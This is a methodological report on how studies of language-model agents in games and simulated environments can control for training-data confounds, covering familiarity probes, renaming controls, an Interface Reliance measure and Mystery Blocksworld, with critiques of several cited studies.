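# Experimental controls for training-data confounds in studies of language-model agents

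## What the confound is and what a control has to show

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions in an environment, over one or more steps, and receives the results. Researchers place these agents in games, markets and simulated companies to learn how they cooperate, compete or plan. But the models were trained on large collections of text that include game theory textbooks, reports of experiments with human players and sometimes the environment under study. Training on this text can produce an effect that looks just like the one a study claims to measure, which is called a training-data confound. A control for it is an extra condition that changes one thing, such as the names in a game or the model's training data, and keeps everything else the same.

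### An agent that cooperates

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) gave five models the standard version in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none.

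A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So in a single round, two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. They also defect in the last round of a longer game if they know it is the last. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore gains them nothing, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

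A perfectly selfish player can have good reason to cooperate when the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose the game stops after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after (the strategy GRIM). Cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/w. Defecting from the start earns 5 once and then 1 in each remaining round, for an average of 5 + (1/w − 1). Cooperation therefore does at least as well whenever w is one half or less.

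Pal and colleagues labelled the two options L and R, avoided the usual language of the dilemma, and told the models only that the interaction would last "several rounds". They asked each model for its opening move 50 times. Four of the five cooperated every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times.

The models may have cooperated because they worked out from the payoffs that cooperation earns more in a long game. They may instead have recognised the game and recalled what the literature recommends, since labelling the moves L and R doesn't disguise the best-known payoff numbers in the field. They may have copied the way people in their training data treat a partner. Or their developers may have trained them to be agreeable, which would lead them to cooperate.

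The further experiments narrow this down only partly. When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one, and the other four cooperated to the end. Last-round defection is the best move whatever a player believes about its partner, so those four were not acting on the incentives in that round. But GPT-5's defection does not show that it reasoned its way to the move, because textbook treatments of the game teach it. The models' agreeableness also changed with the prompt. Adding the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost constantly, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results in the wider literature, where models are surprisingly cooperative in this game and easily swayed by extra information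 in the prompt.

### From training to episode

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing roughly how a model learns its behaviour. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) describes the model as acquiring patterns, facts and reasoning abilities all through this same process. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into one that follows instructions. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses and optimisation against human preferences or some other reward.

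Each time the model acts, it receives a prompt containing the rules, the history so far and perhaps a persona. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, assembles that prompt, passes the chosen action to the environment and stores any memory. An episode is one run of the environment from first move to last, such as a ten-round game.

A model's weights normally stay fixed within an episode. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a fixed map from context to a probability distribution over the next token, with the context growing as results come in. They treat the model as one component of a larger system that may also include persistent memory and a separate rule for choosing actions. They also warn that a head start from pretraining can be mistaken for learning during the episode. For example, if an agent cooperates more in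 round eight than in round one, it may have responded to its partner, or it may be following a familiar story in which wary strangers come to trust each other.

In this report, a learned prior is what training has inclined the model to believe or do before it sees the environment. In-context reasoning is choosing actions based on the rules, observations and history in the prompt.

### Four kinds of exposure

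Exposure means that relevant text is present in the training data, whether or not the model uses it. Saying that a model has "seen" an environment can refer to at least four different conditions, though researchers often treat them as one. A control that removes one condition can leave the others in place.

The most direct confound is exposure during training to the exact environment or its solution. Examples are a page that gives the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a worked answer, or a walkthrough of a text adventure. A model that has seen such text can play well by retrieval alone.

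A model may also have seen a game's rules in training under a different description. Any game in which lone defection beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and lone cooperation comes last is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs and whatever the players are called. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark of strategic reasoning in simple games, argues that famous games may be easier for models because related material is in the training data, but that this familiarity does not mean the benchmark's own items leaked.

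Exposure to a genre or stock plot is a still looser form of the confound, because no published text has to contain the rules. A scenario in which one of two business partners finds a chance to cheat brings expectations about how such stories go. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises experiments in which Lorè and Heydari told models that they were dealing with a diplomatic relation or a casual friend. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to this framing but showed little grasp of the game's structure. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the mechanism is not unique to it.

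The last kind of exposure is to the published test itself, meaning its prompts, items or answers. Most of the machine-learning literature calls this data leakage or contamination. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) defines it as the unintentional inclusion of evaluation data in a model's construction, and counts an item as leaked if the training data contains something semantically equivalent. Verbatim matching would miss many such items, because paraphrased and translated test items can get past standard filters and still inflate scores (*When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, 2026). Publishing an agent study creates this exposure. Pal and colleagues print their full prompt in their paper, so any model whose training data extends past January 2026 may have trained on it.

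*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research, gives direct evidence of how much this last kind can matter. It fine-tuned models to detect software vulnerabilities, with 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the test set mixed into the training data. Scores rose almost linearly with the leaked share. At 20 per cent, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) was already 0.08 to 0.11 above the clean baseline. However, the task was classification with one right answer per item, and ten epochs of fine-tuning on the test items is much more exposure than a stray web page in pretraining. The experiment shows that leakage can inflate a score, but it does not estimate how far a published prompt would shift an agent's choices in a game.

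### Knowing, using, and where it came from

Even if the model was exposed to the material in training, a study still has to establish three separate things: whether the model retained the material, whether it uses the material in this environment, and where the behaviour came from.

A dispute from 2025 shows how easily these are confused. In the experiment, agents met in random pairs and each picked a label. Both gained 100 points if the labels matched and lost 50 if they differed, and after many pairings the whole population tended to settle on one label. The experimenters described this as a social convention emerging spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might just be reproducing published findings about coordination games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked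 whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and named the best move after a success, though they were worse at predicting how the whole population would converge.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the team that ran the original experiment, argues that recognising a game does not prove that a model draws on this knowledge when it plays. Its best argument compares the strategy a model recommended with how the populations behaved. When asked for the optimal strategy, the model recommended locking in to the first label that worked. A population that did this rigidly would never agree, because different pairs would lock in to different labels, yet the populations did agree. Small committed minorities could also overturn a settled convention, which is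 hard to explain if the agents were reproducing a memorised outcome.

These are good arguments against a fixed script. They are weaker against a looser prior, such as a tendency to favour whatever label has worked lately. Agents with that tendency could converge and could also follow a stubborn minority, and nothing in the experiment shows whether the tendency came from training data or from thinking about the rules. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the general point is difficult to test conclusively. They also report, from informal trials in early 2024, that most models said they based their choices in another classic game, the ultimatum game, on the existing literature. (A model's account of its own choices is weak evidence of use, but it is a reason for worry.)

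Neither side has evidence about where the agents' behavior comes from. Barrie and Törnberg think this problem can't be solved for simulations like these without strict control over the training data.

The available controls divide along these lines:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe | Asks the model about the environment before it acts there | Knowledge |
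| Renaming control | Puts new names on unchanged rules | Use of knowledge tied to the names |
| Invented-rule environment | Writes rules that have no known published model | Whether the behaviour needs exposure to the rules |
| Date-based test | Uses events after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data runs out | Whether the behaviour needs knowledge of the outcome |
| Training-stage comparison | Runs a base model and its post-trained versions side by side | Origin, down to a stage of training |
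| Corpus search | Looks for the relevant text in a training corpus open to inspection | Exposure, and so a possible origin |
| Training-data attribution | Estimates how much particular documents contributed to an output | Origin, as an estimate |
| Changed training data | Adds or removes documents and trains again | Origin, by experiment |

The controls in the upper rows need few resources and work on any model a researcher can query. Most of those in the lower rows need access to model weights, a corpus or a training budget. This is a large part of why published studies make more claims about origin than they test.

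### Prior and reasoning are not opposites

A model's ability to reason is itself a product of training data, which is one reason the controls can't be treated as a test of memory against reasoning. A model that computes the value of cooperating from the payoffs and w is using algebra it learned from text, so the controls cannot uncover a reasoning ability that is independent of training.

Using a prior can also be sensible. A person who has studied game theory and recognises a prisoner's dilemma would be foolish to work everything out from scratch. Barrie and Törnberg cite research showing that economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. They call this a human form of data leakage, but nobody concludes from it that the students were not thinking.

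How much a prior from training data matters depends on the claim. If a company wants to know whether its purchasing agent will cheat a supplier, the prior is part of the agent and the test should include it, provided the test resembles the job. If a researcher claims that conventions arise among agents with no prior idea of how conventions form, anything the agents learned about this in training undermines the result.

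Let P(a | c, D) be the probability that the agent takes action a in context c after training on data D. Every action depends on both c and D, so the question of which one produced it has no general answer. A study can instead compare P(a | c, D) with P(a | c′, D), where only the context has changed, or with P(a | c, D′), where only the training data has changed. The first comparison measures sensitivity to something in the prompt, such as a name or a payoff, and the second measures the effect of exposure to particular training data. Experiments that vary only c can make a claim about a behavior's origin more or less plausible, but they do not test it, because it is a claim about D.

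### An origin claim: cooperation that rises with the stakes

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Their prisoner's dilemma uses penalties, so lower is better. Players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the partner gets 10. They multiplied all four numbers by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages, with either cooperative or selfish personas.

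Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number changes no best response, so an agent that only minimised its expected penalty would play the same way at all three levels. But the share of play that the researchers' classifier labelled "always defect" fell from about 39 per cent at the lowest stakes to about 18 per cent at the highest. Huynh and colleagues compare this with a model from evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies spread by imitation. That model puts about 97 per cent of the population on "always defect" at the highest stakes. They argue that the gap reflects alignment training (post-training toward helpful and prosocial behaviour) and human-like reasoning patterns the models inherited from their data.

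The scaling design is a good control for one explanation, since the payoff structure alone cannot account for the shift, but it does not test the origin claim. The experiment varied stakes, language, persona and model, but did not alter any model's training. It also included no base model, so the results don't show what the stake response looked like before alignment training. A replication on three smaller open-weight models also found cooperation rising from the lowest stakes, which Huynh and colleagues take as strong evidence that the pattern belongs to language models as a class. That may be true, but shared pretraining text, similar post-training or a shared prompt would also produce this agreement between models.

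The gap from the evolutionary model also cannot substitute for the missing conditions. In that model, selection strength and payoff size enter as a product. Huynh and colleagues held selection strength fixed, so raising the stakes tenfold is mathematically the same as making selection ten times stronger. The predicted wave of defection therefore describes a population under harsher selection, not how one player responds to larger payoffs. The gap combines the effects of everything the model leaves out, including personas, wording and training of every kind.

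A more basic problem with the appeal to human data is the evidence cited for it. Huynh and colleagues write that people in real repeated games tend to cooperate more as the consequences of error grow, and they cite two works. One reviews experiments on the centipede game, which is a different game. In the other, *Friend or Foe?* (2006), List studied 117 prisoner's dilemmas played for $200 to $16,400 on an American television show. His contestants played once, not repeatedly, and his first result was that "Stakes do not have an important effect on play." If that is how people behave, a model that cooperates more at higher stakes has not inherited the pattern from them. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human data on the same payoffs and do not claim that models and people behave alike, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

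The shape of the effect also suggests that models may simply treat fractions of a point as trivial. In a second analysis, which used a different statistical method, the share of "always defect" was 48 per cent at a multiplier of 0.1, 28 per cent at 1 and 30 per cent at 10. Nearly all of the change falls between the first two settings, where the penalties go from decimals like 0.2 and 0.6 to whole numbers. In the open-weight runs, cooperation was highest at multipliers of 1 and 10 and stopped rising at 100 and 1,000. No one has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by stating the smallest penalties in a smaller unit, so that they too appear as whole numbers.

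If the effect survived that check, the next step would be to run the same games on a base model and on the post-trained version made from it. If the base model already responded to stakes, alignment training could not be the only source of the response. If the response appeared only after post-training, that would support the half of the paper's explanation that concerns alignment training. The half about human data would still need to be tested with human players on the same payoffs and, to find out whether the data causes the response, by changing the training data itself.

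## Testing what the model already knows about the environment

A familiarity probe takes little effort and helps researchers decide which other controls are worth running, but it can't show whether an agent uses what it knows.

### Running the probes

The researcher should run the probes in fresh conversations, with the model version, system prompt and sampling settings of the main experiment and with web search turned off. Nothing from the probe should reach the agent's context, because a model that has just explained the textbook prisoner's dilemma may be more likely to play by the textbook. Each question needs repeated sampling, and the scoring rule should exist before the answers do. A full set looks like this:

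1. Give the name of the environment and ask for its rules, moves, scoring and best strategy, with explicit permission to answer "unknown".
2. Set a multiple-choice quiz on the rules, as the makers of *Mars* did for the survival game Crafter. The best questions cover details that a newcomer could not guess, such as how long a penalty lasts.
3. Supply the opening of a script, walkthrough or map and ask for the continuation. Compare the result with the original and also with a different work of the same type.
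4. If the environment is visual, shuffle a series of frames and ask the model to put them in order.
5. Put made-up games through the same tests. Any knowledge that the model claims of them is a false positive. A few very famous games belong in the set too, to check that the model admits to knowledge when it has it.

Researchers can test what a trading agent's model already knows about its environment by asking it to recall past market moves.

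### What a description is worth

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) asked twelve models to describe the study's two games. Liar's Bar is a bluffing card game, and Cleanup is a shared-resource game from multi-agent reinforcement learning research. The Liar's Bar prompt listed seven items, from the make-up of the deck to the optimal strategy, and included instructions to flag uncertainty and not to fabricate rules.

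All eight open-weight models answered that they knew neither game. Of the four commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 didn't know Liar's Bar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unsure of the relevant mechanics, and GPT-4.1 described a different game, with 30 cards in five colours that stand for drinks. All four described Cleanup in its published form, though with mistakes. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, the latter "about 90% sure", both wrote that a "zapped" player is out of action for 25 time steps, which Zeng and Rudzicz mark as wrong.

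Zeng and Rudzicz emphasise that no model reproduced their specific setup, but their Cleanup is their own text adaptation, so even a model with perfect knowledge of the published game would have failed that test. The Cleanup prompt also named the research field and the software suite that the game comes from, which makes the four positive answers weaker evidence that the models already knew the game. The eight denials are hard to interpret because the study included no made-up games and no famous ones, so those models may have lacked the knowledge or may just have been following the instruction not to fabricate. And a model whose training data never included the name Liar's Bar was probably still trained on text about Cheat, the old card game in which players lay cards face down, announce what they are and risk a challenge.

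Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) come close to making the missing comparison in *OmniGameArena*, although they interpret it differently. They built twelve new games and searched the web beforehand to make sure that the games' names, rule descriptions and scoring events were not already online. Then they showed screenshots to a representative model (they give Gemini as the example) and asked it to name each game and describe its mechanics. They repeated the test on three older benchmarks made from existing games.

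| Benchmark | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| lmgame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

These games were new, so there were no published rules to leak. The model must have worked out the mechanics of half of them from the picture and from its experience of similar games (the twelve include a parkour course and a side-scrolling platformer). The 50 per cent is therefore a rough false-positive rate for this probe, though Lin and colleagues treat it as a reduced level of leakage. It also means that memory can't fully explain the 100 per cent on the older games.

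### Scoring a quiz

Small probes can mislead even when their questions are good. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, tested two models with questions about specific situations in one representative game from each subgenre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no signs of contamination, while GPT-4o showed "contamination and hallucination" in 3 of 10 questions. Contamination and hallucination are opposite findings, since an invented answer indicates that the model lacks the real one, so they need separate counts. Ten questions are also too few for a reliable estimate. A model that could answer a quarter of such questions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of missing all ten, and a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

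A larger quiz still needs separate corrections for blind guessing and educated guessing. Suppose a researcher writes 40 four-option questions about the target game and 40 about made-up games of the same genre, and the model gets 28 of the first set right (70 per cent) and 16 of the second (40 per cent).

Blind guessing would get 25 per cent. The usual correction subtracts this and rescales, so that chance scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1:

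- target game: (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60
- made-up games: (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

The model cannot know anything about the made-up games, so its 0.20 comes from hints in the wording and from how such games usually work. It presumably had the same help with the target game. Let k be the share of answers that the model really knows, and f its success rate on the rest, taken from the made-up games. Its accuracy p on the target game is then k + (1 − k)f, which gives

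k = (p − f) / (1 − f) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

So the estimate falls from 70 per cent to 50 per cent. Even with 80 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the lower estimate runs from roughly 15 to 70 per cent. That calculation assumes the questions are independent, which questions about a single game rarely are.

The made-up games have to be plausible, so their rules should follow the conventions of the genre about as often as the target game's rules do. If the researcher picks the "correct" answers at random instead, every model will score about 25 per cent and f will not measure educated guessing.

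### Scripts, maps and shuffled frames

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six well-known video games, includes the most varied set of probes among these studies. For Super Mario Bros, the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of level 1-1 and asked six models to restore the order, 15 times each. The best model, o3, scored 31 per cent, against 9 per cent for random ordering. The score appears to be the share of frames in the correct position, although the paper calls it pairwise accuracy, because a random order would get half of all pairs right. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher overall, with a correlation of −0.71 between Kendall's τ (a measure of agreement between two orderings) and leaderboard rank, where 1 is the best.

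That correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), and *lmgame-Bench* concludes that visual contamination is negligible. But with six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The frame-ordering score can also overstate prior exposure, because a model that had never seen Mario could order some frames by noticing that the scenery scrolls as he runs. Testing the models on frames from an unpublished level would show how much of the score comes from such cues.

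A text version of the probe gives better evidence. The researchers asked five models to describe the layouts of levels 1-1 and 1-2, then compared the results with a fan wiki's descriptions using Sentence-BERT, a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. If the models had memorised the levels, each description should have matched its own level best. But all five models' descriptions of level 1-2 were closer to the wiki's description of level 1-1 than their descriptions of level 1-1 were. For o3, the scores were 0.80 and 0.75 respectively. The models were apparently describing generic Mario levels.

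The result was different for Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama with widely available fan transcripts. The researchers asked models to write the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then compared these with the originals. The two real scripts have a similarity of 0.60 to each other, which gives a baseline for the overlap between different cases. The text o3 produced scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the correct cases and about 0.60 against the wrong ones, which is strong evidence of knowledge specific to each case.

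Across eleven models, total similarity to the scripts had a correlation of 0.77 with game score and −0.91 with leaderboard rank. *lmgame-Bench* takes this to confirm that models may benefit from memorised content. The correlations could also arise because more capable models both remember more text and play better. Individual models depart from the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had almost the same similarity to the scripts (1.66 and 1.65 out of 2), but Claude scored 6 in the game and o1 scored 26.

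### When the correlation disappears

The researchers then tried to suppress the models' recall of the game. They replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. They also told the models to forget what they knew of the game, to give a cause, evidence and effect for every action, and to assess whether they were relying on memory or reasoning.

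*lmgame-Bench* compared six models before and after the intervention, and the correlation between script similarity and rank went from −0.943 (p = 0.005) to −0.700 (p = 0.120). The second correlation is not statistically significant but is still large, although the paper describes the correlation as having disappeared. With six models, the 95 per cent interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.96 to +0.26, which includes the original value, so the data are compatible with both a large effect of the intervention and no effect.

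Because the researchers made all the changes together, even a correlation of zero would not show which change had produced it. Masking and paraphrasing change what the model can recognise. The demand for causal explanations may improve play for unrelated reasons, and an instruction to forget doesn't remove anything from the weights. A clearer analysis would compare each model's score on the original text with its score on the masked text, and test whether scores fell most for the models that knew the script best. It would also mask an unfamiliar case in the same way, to check whether masking simply makes the text harder to follow.

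As further support, the paper reports that ratings of the models' reasoning predicted the new ranking (r = −0.85, p = 0.031). But the rater was o3, one of the six contestants, and a model could write a well-reasoned explanation for an answer it had recalled.

### Knowing without doing, and the reverse

A model can know something about an environment without using it. When asked one of *FlashAdventure*'s questions, GPT-4o revealed knowledge specific to the game, but it failed to carry out the corresponding action when it played. *FlashAdventure* calls this a "knowing-doing gap", a term from BALROG. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o completed 4.6 per cent of the games' milestones and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6.6 per cent, so anything GPT-4o remembered about the games gave it no visible advantage.

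The knowledge may still have had an effect. The same study found that GPT-4o's setup was especially prone to visual perception errors in one of the games, and an agent that knows which object to click but can't locate it on the screen will look the same as one that has forgotten. A separate experiment in *FlashAdventure* gave Claude the correct subtasks as hints, which suggests a way to tell how much knowledge could matter. With the hints, Claude reached every milestone in a Sherlock Holmes game in 758 turns, after reaching only one in 1,000 turns without them. In an office escape game, it couldn't reach the first milestone even with the hints. Prior knowledge is therefore a serious confound in the Holmes game and a much smaller one in the escape game, where this agent couldn't have used it.

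A failed probe does not prove that the agent starts without relevant knowledge. The model may not recall a game from its name but may recognise it from its payoff table. Post-training may also have taught the model to decline when it is unsure, and a prompt that forbids fabrication makes declining more likely. A learned prior also need not be a fact that the model can state. For example, a general lean towards cooperating with strangers will affect every move in a prisoner's dilemma but won't show up in a quiz. None of the four studies tests for this directly, but the model in Lin and colleagues' study described the mechanics of half the games without recognising any of them, which shows that an agent can bring usable expectations to a game it can't name.

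One easy check is to look at the moves the agent makes before it receives any feedback. If it acts on a published rule that it couldn't have learned from the prompt or the screen, it is drawing on its training, even if its answers in the probe showed no knowledge of the rule.

### Choosing the next control

The pattern of results across the probes is more useful here than any single score:

| Result of the probes | Next control |
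|---|---|
| The model knows the rules when it has the name, but doesn't recognise them without it | Renaming control |
| The model recognises the game from its rules or payoffs alone | Invented-rule environment, since new names would hide too little |
| The model reproduces a script, map or solution | New cases or levels under the same rules, together with a renaming control |
| The model recalls how real events turned out | Date-based test |
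| The model does no better than on made-up games | Invented-rule environment that breaks the conventions of the genre |

In the last case, a researcher with an open-data model can also search the training corpus directly, which doesn't depend on the model's answers. If a study compares several models and their results fall in different rows, every model should go through all the controls that any of them needs. Otherwise a difference between two models could come from how the researcher tested them.

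## Renaming things while keeping the rules

A renaming control tests whether an agent plays well only because the names in its prompt match the ones in its training data. The researcher replaces the names of actions, objects and places one-to-one with new ones and changes nothing else.

In symbols, let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let R(s, a) be the reward. The renaming φ gives every state and action a new description, and the new environment has to satisfy

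T′(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a) and R′(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a).

If a is the best move in state s, then φ(a) is the best move in the renamed state φ(s), so the optimal policy is the same except for the names.

These equations cover the rules but not what the agent knows about them. Suppose a household game requires the player to cool an apple, and the prompt never explains that fridges cool things. The player can then infer this rule only from the word "fridge", so renaming the fridge "z14" removes information that any player would need. The prompt should therefore state every rule that the old names implied, in both the original and renamed versions.

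### Building and checking the control

The safest approach is to leave the environment's code alone and put a translation layer between it and the agent. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a layer for 16 environments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. It renames things in the prompt and in every observation, then translates the agent's commands back into the original ones for the environment. It also rejects the old names as invalid, because otherwise an agent could keep using memorised commands and the renaming would test nothing.

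Names can appear in places that are easy to miss. The prompt template in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) names the planning problem in its introduction, file headers and closing checklist, so renaming only the actions and objects would still reveal which problem it is. Some commands are also ordinary words, such as "use", "open" and "task" in SciWorld, a simulated science lab, so replacing every occurrence of these words would garble the instructions.

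The researcher then checks that the two versions are equivalent by replaying logged games. They translate action sequences from the original environment, run them in the renamed version with the same random seed, and compare the state, reward, legal moves and translated observation after every step. The logs should include illegal moves, because error messages often contain old names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) used a similar check for a different purpose, replaying 1,006 stored solutions to confirm that they had reconstructed the available actions correctly. None failed.

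Each run should draw a new mapping, since any single set of names may be unusually easy or hard. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 15 different namings of the same 300 puzzles. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searched automatically for replacement names that make strong models fail, so the choice of names can affect the result. A new mapping also protects against a published one entering later training data. In a two-move game, random mapping makes each label stand sometimes for cooperation and sometimes for defection, which amounts to swapping labels and payoffs together.

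Finally, the new names must not contain hints. Gu and colleagues had several reviewers check their synonyms, but one synonym, "open and enter" for "toggle and go through", still explains the move better than the original. A simple check is to show a fresh model the new names without their descriptions and ask it to match them to functions. If the names are arbitrary symbols, the model should do no better than chance.

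### Original names, synonyms and symbols

A study with only two versions, original names and meaningless symbols, can't explain a drop in performance. The agent may have depended on the exact words, or it may have needed their meaning. Adding a version with synonyms helps to separate these:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Original names minus synonyms | Dependence on the exact wording, since the meaning stays |
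| Synonyms minus symbols | The value of the words' meaning, plus the cost of handling symbols |
| Original names minus symbols | All of these together |

A model that knows a household game well will probably still recognise it when synonyms replace the original names, such as "navigate to" for "go to". Equal scores with the original names and with synonyms therefore do not rule out recall.

Many agent studies measure choices instead of success. In a prisoner's dilemma, the three versions might label the moves "cooperate" and "defect", "collaborate" and "betray", and two random strings. The outcome is then how often the agent picks each move after translation. Synonyms are harder to find here, because "betray" sounds worse than "defect", so it's worth using several pairs. (In market studies, the equivalent step is to replace company names.)

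### Agents trained on recorded play

The best evidence that renaming can detect a training-data confound comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the models' exposure to the training data. In trajectory fine-tuning, a weaker model is trained on a stronger model's recorded moves in an environment. Gu and colleagues asked whether the weaker model learns what the commands do or only which strings to type.

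They fine-tuned four open-weight models on recorded play from AgentGym, a collection of agent environments, and tested each model with all three sets of names before and after training. The synonym set replaced "click" with "press", for example, and the symbol set replaced commands with z1, z2 and so on. In every version, the prompt described what each command did.

Subtracting the scores before training from the scores after it gives the gain under each set of names, in points:

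| Model and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B in ALFWorld (household tasks) | +23.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B in SciWorld (science experiments) | +26.6 | +14.3 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B in WebShop (online shopping) | +79.3 | +74.6 | +72.1 |

In the ALFWorld case, almost all of the improvement depended on the exact commands. In WebShop, more than 90 per cent of the improvement remained after either change. Gu and colleagues summarise each result by averaging the synonym and symbol scores. This hides the difference between the two scores, which is the reason to run three versions.

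Many of the losses came from trained agents using the old commands. After training, Gemma3-4B tried an old command about 13 times per SciWorld task when the new names were synonyms and 14 times when they were symbols, but before training it almost never did. In logged episodes from WebShop and ALFWorld, trained agents kept typing the old commands even after error messages gave the new ones to use.

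Gu and colleagues also tested agents that other teams had fine-tuned on AgentBench, an older collection of tasks. On AgentBench's version of WebShop, the score of one such agent, AgentLM-14B, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. But GPT-5 mini, which they count as untrained on AgentBench, fell from 36.2 to only 34.2 with synonyms and to 1.3 with symbols. So a large drop with symbols but not with synonyms is not evidence that an agent memorised commands.

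Gu and colleagues suggest that models learn what commands mean more reliably when an environment has few commands and many training examples. Several of their results fit this, but AgentLM-14B's performance still collapsed on WebShop, which has only two commands.

### Interface Reliance

An agent can fail in a renamed environment for many reasons, so Gu and colleagues also measure preference directly. They let the agent use the original command and its synonym in the same episode, with identical effects, and count how often it picks each. For K tasks, with n_orig and n_syn as the counts in each task, Interface Reliance is

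IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (n_orig + α) / (n_syn + α) ) ].

The constant α, set to 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means that the agent has no preference, and a higher ratio means that it favours the original names. Each experiment is run twice, with each set of names listed first once, in case the agent prefers whichever comes first.

Taking logarithms stops a few long tasks from dominating the average. Suppose an agent uses the original command 20 times and the synonym never in one task, then uses the synonym once and the original never in another. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is about 3.2.

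In SciWorld, training raised IR from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.79 to 3.94 for Qwen3-14B. The highest value in the study was 15.5, for an AgentLM model in AgentBench's ALFWorld. Gu and colleagues describe this as near-exclusive use of the original action names, but their list of replacements for that environment contains only the output labels THOUGHT and ACTION, which became THINK and MOVE. The value therefore reflects the agent's reliance on a response format, not memorised household commands.

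IR is useful but needs careful reading:

- A value above 1 can come from general training. GPT-3.5 scored 2.72 without fine-tuning when it had to choose between "bash" and "exec", probably because "bash" is the usual name for that kind of command. The comparison that matters is the same model before and after exposure.
- The formula gives exactly 1 for a task in which the agent makes no recognised call at all. AgentLM's IR in WebShop was about 1 even though synonyms had ruined its score there, so studies should report the raw counts as well.
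- Task length limits the value. With α = 1, an agent that makes one call per task can't score above 2, however strong its preference.
- The paper gives two ways of combining the runs, and they can disagree. If the counts are 20 and 0 in one order and 10 and 10 in the other, averaging the counts first gives 2.7 and averaging the logarithms gives 4.6.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Researchers were disguising planning problems well before anyone tested agents this way. In Blocksworld, a classic problem, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems and on disguised copies called Mystery Blocksworld. The idea came from the Mystery domain by the planning researcher Drew McDermott, as the paper's first version explains. In one disguise, "pick up"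 becomes "attack", and one block "craves" another instead of being on top of it. A second disguise replaces the names with random strings.

With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 problems with the original names, 26 with the misleading names and 12 with the random ones. Conventional planning programs do equally well on all three versions. GPT-4's drop was strong evidence that it couldn't plan from the stated rules alone. But the study didn't test synonyms, so its results can't establish whether GPT-4 had relied on familiar Blocksworld text or on the ordinary meaning of words like "stack". Misleading names also replace the ordinary meaning with a wrong one, which the agent has to ignore.

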